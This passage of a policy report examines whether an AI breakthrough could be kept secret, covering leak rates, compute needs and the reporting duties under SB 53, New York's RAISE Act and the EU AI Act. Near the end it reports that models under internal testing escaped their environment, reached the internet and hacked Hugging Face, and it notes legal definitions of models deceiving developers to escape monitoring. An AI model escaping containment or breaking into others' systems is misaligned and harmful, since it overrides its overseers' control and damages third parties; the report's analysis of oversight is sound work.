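The table appears to support the rule of thumb. Anthropic kept its first Claude from the public for about nine months when it had fewer than 100 people, and OpenAI kept GPT-4 unreleased for seven months when it had 375. Anthropic kept Mythos secret for one month when it had 2,500 people.

But the companies' own announcement schedules explain much of this pattern. Anthropic planned to announce Mythos soon, so the secret would have lasted only about six weeks even if nothing had leaked. The table can't show how long Anthropic could have hidden the model if it had wanted to keep it secret for a year. Few journalists also covered AI companies closely in 2022, whereas by 2026 Anthropic was one of the most closely watched companies in the world. A firm of 100 people under the same scrutiny might have lost its secret just as quickly.

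The cryptography discoveries fit the rule less well. They seem to have stayed secret longer than Mythos did, for three to six months, at companies with thousands of employees. This was probably because the companies limited who could see them and the government wanted them kept quiet. Fewer employees had a reason to use an encryption flaw than to use a powerful new model, so the number who knew could stay small even as the companies grew.

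Any estimate of how discreet the insiders were depends heavily on that number. If 300 people knew for four months and one of them made a revealing disclosure, the rate was one disclosure in 100 person-years, or 0.01 a year for each insider. That is about twice the rate for the FBI's hair analysts and nearly 300 times the highest rate that fits the Bletchley veterans' silence. If 3,000 people knew, the rate would still be about 30 times the Bletchley figure. But one disclosure is too few to establish a rate, and this case is in the record only because the secret came out.

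Small AI companies are almost absent from the record. One of the few, Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had about 20 employees in early 2025 and had told the public almost nothing about its methods. It may or may not have had a breakthrough to hide. DeepSeek, which was also small compared with its American rivals, chose to publish research on its methods.

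The table also leaves out some of the large companies' secrets. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after examining them, but he doesn't name the models or the companies that built them.

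## Where could a transformative AI system be built unseen?

A small startup, a small team inside a leading laboratory, or a state project could plausibly build a transformative AI system before the public heard about it. All three would need researchers, chips and money, but they would get them from different people, who would notice different things. The entries below are rough judgments based on the historical cases.

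| | Small startup | Team inside a leading laboratory | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Most of the staff, plus investors: perhaps 50 to 200 | Perhaps 30 to several hundred | Probably thousands |
| Footprint | Small, but conspicuous for a company of that size | Large, but the secret work adds little to it | Very large if it builds its own sites |
| Outside contacts | Investors, recruits, chip or cloud suppliers | Few new ones, because the company already has money and machines | Contractors, legislators, foreign spies |
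| Main difficulty | Too little computing power | Colleagues who want to use the system | Rival governments looking for it |

The laboratory team has the best chance of staying hidden because it can have as few insiders as a startup and use machines that outsiders already know about. The startup may not be able to build the system at all.

### Two companies with small staffs

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a small staff can come close to the leading companies. It had roughly 200 employees when it matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. By its own account, it trained V3, the base model for its reasoning system, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months. The published sizes of the model and its training data imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of a 10^26-operation run. At the world average of roughly 0.7 kilowatts per chip, the machines needed less than 2 megawatts, which an ordinary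 data center could supply without attracting attention.

These figures cover only the final run, and DeepSeek noted that its published cost left out earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, roughly 25 times as many as the final run used. If so, DeepSeek had the staff of a startup but the computing power of a much larger company. Because High-Flyer funded it, DeepSeek also didn't have to pitch to investors, which is how many startups reveal what they are working on.

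Safe Superintelligence had about 20 employees in early 2025 but had raised about $3 billion by that spring. It has not disclosed how much computing power it uses. Google announced in April 2025 that it would supply the company with chips, so at least one outsider can see how many it rents.

That money would easily cover a single training run. Renting 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days, enough for 10^26 operations, would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. Safe Superintelligence could have paid for about 20 such runs if it had spent its money on nothing else.

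### How much computing power would an outsider need?

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. To measure how quickly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They assumed that a model's score, C, rises with the logarithm of its training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

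Here k measures how much extra computing power helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Llama, Meta's open models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

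This estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave different values of k, so the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 (no improvement) to 50. When Ho and colleagues included only the models with the best methods, they got a factor of about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations this year will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3. A small company could then reproduce what the leaders already have, but to surprise the world it would have to build something before they did, and the leaders' methods improve too. A startup with a thirtieth of a leader's training compute would need methods about two years ahead of the leader's to build an equally capable model.

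The leaders themselves use less compute than outsiders thought. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), these included models that pushed the frontier, and outside estimates of training compute had long been too high.

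AI companies usually keep these figures from competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, published the same figure that day. He admitted that disclosing it would have some downside for the company but thought the issue was too important to keep secret, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Some readers concluded that secret projects were easier than they had thought. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong worried that computing sites too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to build dangerous systems, or might already be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more computation, since the claim covered only "most" of them. Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that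 newer methods might cut this to 10^26.

These are guesses, but if Nesov is right, a startup would need about 30 times the compute DeepSeek used for V3 to match Fable 5, along with methods that Anthropic hasn't published.

### Why one training run isn't enough

Kaplan also wrote that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test ideas, most of which fail, before they commit to a large run. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and the facilities behind it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The hypothetical $140 million run would be less than 1.5 per cent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but the amount left for experiments is probably still far beyond a startup's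 budget.

A startup can't avoid this cost by testing everything on tiny models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little or even do harm in small training runs, and are worthwhile only in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model at a time, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A startup that could afford only the small test might well drop the idea.

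Experiments on small models fit this explanation. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 operations, combining the public methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year, much slower than the sixfold estimate.

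The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Patel and Han tested only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from the later stages. Still, their result is partly good news for small companies, since anyone can download the public data that produced most of the gain.

A simple formula gives a sense of how much a shortage of compute slows research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

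progress = constant × (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A startup with as much research labor as a leading laboratory but a hundredth of its research compute would progress at about an eighth of the laboratory's speed. To keep up, it would need about 43 times as much labor as the laboratory. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, could supply some of that labor, but running them also requires compute.

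The exponents are assumptions, and no formula of this kind accounts for a startup that finds an approach the leaders have missed. That could happen, and it would be the hardest case to foresee. But a small outsider seems much more likely to repeat a leader's breakthrough a year or two later than to make the first one.

### A small team inside a large laboratory

A team inside a leading laboratory already has the chips, the data and the unpublished methods. The charts in Kaplan's article showed how far a laboratory's internal models can be ahead of its products. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had revealed an unreleased November model of its own. Both companies volunteered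 this information as part of a debate about how to slow AI development. Otherwise, the public might not have learned of the models until they became products.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, guesses in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that leading AI companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before telling the public. He predicts that company leaders will keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) secret for longer, while using it to automate their research and build still more powerful systems. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task.

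Kokotajlo thinks the leaders of a transformative AI project will want to keep it secret because they will fear a public backlash and expect competitors to race harder if they find out. They may also worry that somebody will shut the project down, much as the Manhattan Project's leaders worried that Congress would shut down theirs.

He expects the people who know the latest systems' capabilities to be "a few teams within an internal silo, plus leadership & security", but doesn't say how many people that is. He thinks only a few dozen people will have the job of working out whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their concerns to take seriously. His main objection to secrecy is that if those few people wrongly conclude that the system is safe, nobody outside will be able to correct them, and if they are right, they will have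 enormous power.

Automation makes such a small group plausible. AI research normally takes many people to write code, run experiments and interpret the results, and each of them learns something about the project. If AI agents do most of this work, the company can move forward without telling more employees. Kokotajlo contrasts AGI with two Google projects that needed many staff. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, and Maven analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon. Both became public in 2018, when employees objected.

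AI agents also don't change jobs or have friends who are journalists. But a hacker who reached their records could read everything they had worked on. Kokotajlo also says companies will have to decide whether an AI should ever alert the public or the government if its developers seem to have corrupted it. An AI trained to do so might be more likely to expose misconduct than the employees it replaced.

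### Reasons to doubt it

The most obvious objection is the industry's record of leaks. Reporters learned about Q* within days of Sam Altman's dismissal, about Mythos from a badly configured website, and about OpenAI's cryptography worries from an internal message. Yet the secrets about a system's existence that can be dated lasted from one month to about nine, which is close to Kokotajlo's estimate. The record therefore supports a delay of several months, but gives much less reason to expect one of several years unless security improves as much as he predicts.

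People also have to believe a leak, and a claim that a company has built AGI would sound like marketing to many people. An anonymous employee would struggle to prove it without documents or access to the system.

Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so experts can guess what a company has before the company announces it. The scores compiled by Ho and colleagues give this some support. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, a hidden model three to nine months ahead would be 0.14 to 0.41 points better than any public model, which is less than that gap and should not astonish anyone.

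But the trend can change when a surprise would matter most. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. If a company automated its research and doubled or tripled its pace, an outsider using the old trend would underestimate its internal models by more each month. A forecast also estimates only what companies in general can probably do, so it can't confirm that a particular company has done it.

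Companies also have good reasons to let many employees use their best models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. A company that restricted its best model to 30 people would slow down everyone else. Secrecy would slow research less if agents could do the work without those other employees.

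Kokotajlo says he could be wrong if an AI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers to become generally intelligent, because its developer could hardly hide it. He doesn't expect this to be necessary.

### How much research can agents do without people?

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to train larger systems or release them.

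OpenAI's agents are improving quickly but unevenly. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

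A company could probably use agents to replace some of the people who watch training runs overnight and so know that a large run is happening. It would still need engineers to make the finished model run efficiently, and those engineers can see how capable the model is.

People also have to check the agents' work and take over when agents can't finish a task alone, as happened with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. A team of 30 that relied on agents for most of its research might need more experts to do this, and they would become insiders too.

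METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers can't fully check the estimate.

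Greenblatt's formula converts this into a rough headcount. Doubling the pace of progress with the same compute takes about 3.5 times as much research labor. If AI supplied all the extra labor, about 285 researchers with agents could do what 1,000 did before. For 30 people to do the same work, agents would have to multiply each person's output by 33.

Even 285 is probably too low. Tadepalli points out that Anthropic had good reason to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive. On that basis, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80 per cent. The calculation also treats faster progress on tests as faster research, which is only roughly true. A leading laboratory therefore seems to need hundreds of researchers to keep up its present pace, though not all of them need to know about its most sensitive project.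 If OpenAI gets its automated researcher by March 2028, the number of researchers needed could become much smaller.

### A state project

A government could run its own project, take over a company's, or merge several companies' projects. It could use classification laws and security clearances that a private company lacks. But a merged project might have thousands of insiders, and foreign intelligence services would have a stronger reason to look for it.

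Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how combining Western projects would affect the risk of theft. One project would have fewer security systems to defend, and the government would probably help defend them. But a very large project might have more people and buildings for spies to target than several smaller ones combined, and it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. The article concludes that nobody can tell which effect would be stronger.

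Merging projects would also remove people who could expose wrongdoing. When several companies compete, each has experts who can examine the others' claims and a reason to publicize their failures. Forethought notes that a single project would leave fewer independent experts to do this. A single project might therefore be easier for spies to find but harder for the public to learn about.

The signs of a secret project would depend on where the government ran it. If it built new data centers, other countries would have a year or more to find them by satellite. If it took over existing ones, the buildings would look the same, but paying customers would notice if they lost much of their computing power. Foreign analysts might also notice, as Flerov did in 1942, that prominent scientists had stopped publishing.

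The government could come to share a company's secret without formally taking over the company. Kokotajlo argues that company leaders would want to tell the White House about AGI even if they cared only about their own power. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who had been helping to protect it would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. Telling the White House could therefore make the secret last longer. He still expects the Chinese government to find out. The Manhattan Project similarly hid the bomb from Congress but not from Moscow.

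### Thirty insiders or a thousand

Suppose, for illustration, that each insider has a leak rate of 0.001 a year and a company wants to keep a breakthrough secret for six months. With 1,000 insiders, the expected number of leaks is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent. If automation reduced the number of insiders to 30, the chance would fall to 1.5 per cent.

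Suppose rivals would make the same discovery at an average rate of one a year, and any leak would give them enough to catch up. The company can then lose its exclusive lead through either a rival's discovery or a leak.

| Chance within six months | 1,000 insiders | 30 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| An insider leaks the secret | 39% | 1.5% |
| The company loses its exclusive lead | 63% | 40% |
| The public finds out, if half of rediscoverers announce it | 53% | 23% |
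| The public finds out, if no rediscoverer announces it | 39% | 1.5% |

Cutting the number of insiders by 97 per cent nearly eliminates leaks but reduces the chance of losing the lead by only about a third, because the rest of the risk comes from rivals' own research. The assumed rate of one rediscovery a year is a guess, but recent cases suggest it is plausible. DeepSeek matched o1 four months after OpenAI released a preview of it, and Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption within months of each other.

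The assumed leak rate is also uncertain. It is about a quarter of the rate for the FBI's hair analysts, and it matches the 2026 cryptography leak if about 3,000 people knew that secret. If only 300 knew, the rate in that case was ten times the assumed one. At that higher rate, a secret known to 1,000 insiders would almost certainly leak within six months, and one known to 30 would have a 14 per cent chance of leaking.

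For a state project, the insiders' discretion could matter more than their number. If each of 5,000 insiders had a 0.001 chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak within six months would be 92 per cent. If they were as discreet as the Bletchley veterans, it would be at most about 8 per cent.

The bottom row of the table should worry governments most. A rival that makes the same discovery may stay silent for the same reasons as the first company, so two laboratories would have the system without the public knowing about either. Anthropic and OpenAI both told the US government about the encryption weaknesses they found in 2026, but for months neither told the public.

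## Would today's AI rules notice a hidden breakthrough?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell the US government about the encryption weaknesses they found in 2026, though no AI law clearly required it. The three main sets of rules are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. They require companies to report after a large training run, a product release or a serious accident, but none includes a general duty to report a discovery. If a company prefers to keep quiet, officials will hear about a discovery only if it comes with something else the company must report.

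### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting companies that control it or that it controls.

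Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This summary is the only regular report to the state about unreleased models.

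The duty is limited because a company can set a different schedule, if it is reasonable, and has to summarize only the assessments it has made. The summary can therefore leave out a discovery that nobody has assessed.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow too. The model must be able to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The encryption weaknesses don't fit this definition well. A criminal who used one to rob banks might do $1 billion in damage, but a person would carry out the attack, not an unsupervised model. A company could plausibly decide it didn't have to mention such a discovery.

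The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. Anthropic spent about that much on computing power every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent, but it requires somebody to find out about the violation. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, tips and suspicion.

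SB 53 would be even less useful against a secret government project. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

### New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a thorough rewrite of it in March 2026. According to law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the rewrite aligned the act with California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

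The final text, from the New York State Senate, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and requires the same summaries of internal-use assessments. But a developer needs the state's agreement to send the summaries less often than every three months. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Fines again apply only to large developers, and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

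Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, or pay a penalty of $1,000 a day. When registering, they must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but they don't have to disclose what the company has built.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system. Unlike California's, it has broad power to write regulations and can consider additional reporting requirements. Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November the office had opened registration, and the attorney general had announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

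Illinois has since enacted a third state law with nearly identical definitions. The law also requires independent audits of large developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An auditor might find a discovery that a company left out of its own summary, if the team kept records and the auditor could see them.

### The European Union

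The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission can learn about a model before it is trained.

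Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The details are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a safety report on each new model, normally by the time it goes on the market. They have 2 to 15 days to make an initial report of a serious incident, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, and 10 for a death.

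Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

It is unclear how much of this applies to internal deployment. The Act mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before then. According to its preamble, purely internal use generally doesn't count as placing a model on the market, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Apollo Research memorandum on internal deployment sets out arguments on both sides. If a company in San Francisco never intends to sell a model in Europe, it has a good argument that it has no obligations to the Commission. If it plans to sell the model there later, it should already have notified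 the Commission, though the notification would cover the model and not what staff had discovered with it.

### Who can safely report a danger?

A company may leave a discovery out of its reports, but an employee could still tell the authorities. How safely they can do so depends on their job, their location, and whether the company has broken the law.

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety even if the company has done nothing illegal, as long as the danger comes from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the law doesn't protect them if they go to a journalist. Large developers must also let covered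 employees report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the investigation.

This whistleblower protection covers all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But most researchers aren't covered employees. They have only California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations, so a researcher who reports a dangerous but lawful discovery might not be protected.

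In July 2025 the bill protected contractors as well as employees, according to a California Assembly (2025) analysis, but by September an Assembly analysis mentioned only employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. This gap is serious because outside testers, such as those who tried GPT-4 before its release, can also have inside knowledge.

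The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labor law protects whistleblowers more broadly than California's. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. A researcher in a company's New York office could therefore have better protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

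The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. It doesn't clearly cover a discovery that is dangerous but breaks no rule. European courts can't do much for an engineer fired by an American company in California.

| | Contractors | Lawful but dangerous discoveries |
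|---|---|---|
| California, staff who manage safety risks | No | Yes, if the danger fits the definition of catastrophic risk |
| California, other employees | No | No |
| New York | Many | Yes, if there is a specific danger to public health or safety |
| European Union | Yes | Not clearly |

Even good legal protection for employees who speak up does little when very few people know about a breakthrough. At the illustrative leak rate used earlier, 0.001 per person a year, there is a 0.75 per cent chance that at least one of 15 insiders will disclose it within six months. If protection made each of them ten times as likely to speak up, the chance would still be only about 7 per cent. For a small team, requiring the company to report therefore matters more than giving its employees the right to.

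### Three invented cases

In the first case, a startup in San Francisco has 40 employees, $20 million in revenue and $1 billion from investors. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and finds that the model can do most of the startup's research. The company decides to use the model privately for a year.

The startup is a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment doesn't count as revenue. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or send anyone summaries about internal use. It must report critical safety incidents, but the state laws set no fine for a small developer that doesn't. If it releases the model, it has to publish details such as the model's supported languages and intended uses, but not a risk assessment. The EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission applies if the startup intends to sell the model in Europe. Otherwise, the startup could probably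 avoid notifying the Commission.

This case is plausible. Safe Superintelligence had billions from investors but no product to earn revenue from, though it hasn't disclosed whether it has trained a model that large.

In the second case, 15 people at a large laboratory discover that an unreleased model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, can carry out a major cyberattack with no human help. This clearly fits the definition of catastrophic risk, so if the company has assessed the danger, it must include the discovery in its next summary. If the company files every three months, the state would receive that summary an average of six weeks after a prompt assessment.

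Compartmentalization could prevent that assessment. If the 15 people don't include any safety staff, the people who write the summary may not know about the discovery. The 15 may also not be covered employees, and the employees who are covered would have nothing to report. A manager may prefer this arrangement, like the officials in Joseph and Poznansky's model who avoid learning about risky research. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, including the part about internal use, so keeping safety staff away from the project might be a violation, but the attorney general would have to learn about it before acting.

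In the third case, a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the American threshold. After training, researchers let it work on a mathematical problem for several weeks, and it finds a practical way to break a widely used form of encryption.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the computing power used to train a model and to change it later, such as by fine-tuning. They don't count the computing power used to run the finished model, however long it runs. The model therefore stays below the threshold, and neither state requires a report about it, even if the company is very large. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving a smaller model like this one.

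The model is five times over the EU's threshold. If the company sells it in Europe, the Commission should already know about it. But finding a weakness in encryption doesn't count as a serious incident until somebody is harmed. The company might have to update its safety report on the model, although it could argue that the danger comes from the mathematics, which would be just as dangerous if a person had found it.

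| Case | California and New York | EU, if the model is for its market | When an official would learn of the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup of 40 | Report serious incidents; publish basic facts at release | Notify the Commission about the model | Perhaps at release or after an accident |
| Team of 15 in a large laboratory | Summarize internal-use risk assessments every three months | Notify the Commission about the model; submit a safety report by release | Within about three months of an assessment, if there is one |
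| Model below the American threshold | None | Notify the Commission about the model; perhaps update its safety report | Possibly never, unless the company volunteers it |

The second case is the only one that would require a company to report the discovery to a US official on a regular schedule. Even so, the report could come too late. Anthropic kept Mythos secret for only a month, so the press might have reported it before the next summary was due. The encryption weaknesses stayed secret for roughly three to six months, long enough for at least one summary to include them if the company had counted them as a catastrophic risk.

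### Why use thresholds at all?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a company can know before training whether the law will apply. If the law covered only "dangerous" models, a company would have to test a model to learn whether the law required testing. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Revenue is also easy to measure, and the law's introduction states that it aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

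The thresholds do exempt nearly everyone, including the thousands of startups that build products on other companies' models. A run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million, and a company that can afford that can also afford the paperwork.

But because training methods keep improving, models just below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were already below it. The company is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but its internal-use summaries only have to cover models above it.

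Critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, warned that a fixed threshold could eventually cover routine work while missing smaller models with dangerous capabilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to SB 53's introduction, smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and the state may then need new legislation. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, but any change to the threshold would have to come from the legislature.

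SB 53 would have missed GPT-4 during the seven months when OpenAI kept it unreleased. The model's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates, and OpenAI earned far less than $500 million in 2022, so both figures were below the law's thresholds. The EU's rule would have required notice before training finished, assuming that OpenAI already planned to sell the model in Europe. The comparison is a little unfair to California, which chose its computing threshold for the models of 2025, but GPT-4 does show that a company can have the world's best model before it has much revenue.

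Lowering the threshold to the EU's level would cover the third invented case, but the company would still have no clear duty to report what the model had found. The lower threshold also wouldn't cover DeepSeek's V3, whose training used only about a third of that much compute.

Supporters of the state laws defend them as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 makes companies disclose their intentions without any check on what they do. AEI's argument is stronger for ordinary risks, where a false or careless statement may come to light later, than for a hidden breakthrough. If a company hides a breakthrough successfully, nobody outside has a reason to question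 its statements.

### What the first filings show

As far as is known, none of the confidential filings has become public. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, its emergency office must produce an anonymized annual report on incidents, and New York's must do the same from 2028. Reports under the EU AI Act go directly to regulators, which DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts with California's requirement to publish.

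The states may not see one another's filings either. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

The best public evidence of how SB 53 works comes from an incident that no company had to report. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these events triggered the law and that OpenAI itself revealed the hack. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state also said the hack did not meet the reporting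 threshold.

The law's wording helps explain why. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model can break into another company's computers without meeting either condition. If a hack with an identifiable victim doesn't have to be reported, a discovery that has harmed nobody is even less likely to qualify.

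In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face hack but none of the three hypothetical discoveries, unless the model in the second case attacked somebody.

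*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California must ensure companies report enough about serious incidents. A week later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from the Governor of California, presented recommendations that go further: baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during and after training, wider incident reporting, and more transparency about AI that automates AI research. Independent testers might well have noticed what the startup's model could do. They would be less likely to notice the encryption discovery, which came weeks after training, unless they kept checking how the company was using the model.

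## How could monitoring cover both large laboratories and small teams?

Current laws mostly apply only when there is a large training run, a release or an accident. Lawmakers, researchers and the companies themselves have proposed monitoring other things, such as how much a company spends, what its models can do, what its staff work on and who uses the chips. Each method would miss some secret projects, but not the same ones, so a government could cover a lot by combining a few.

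### Research spending

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, proposed regulating companies instead of individual models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The rules would apply to companies that spent more than a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. They could cover everything those companies did with AI, including internal deployment.

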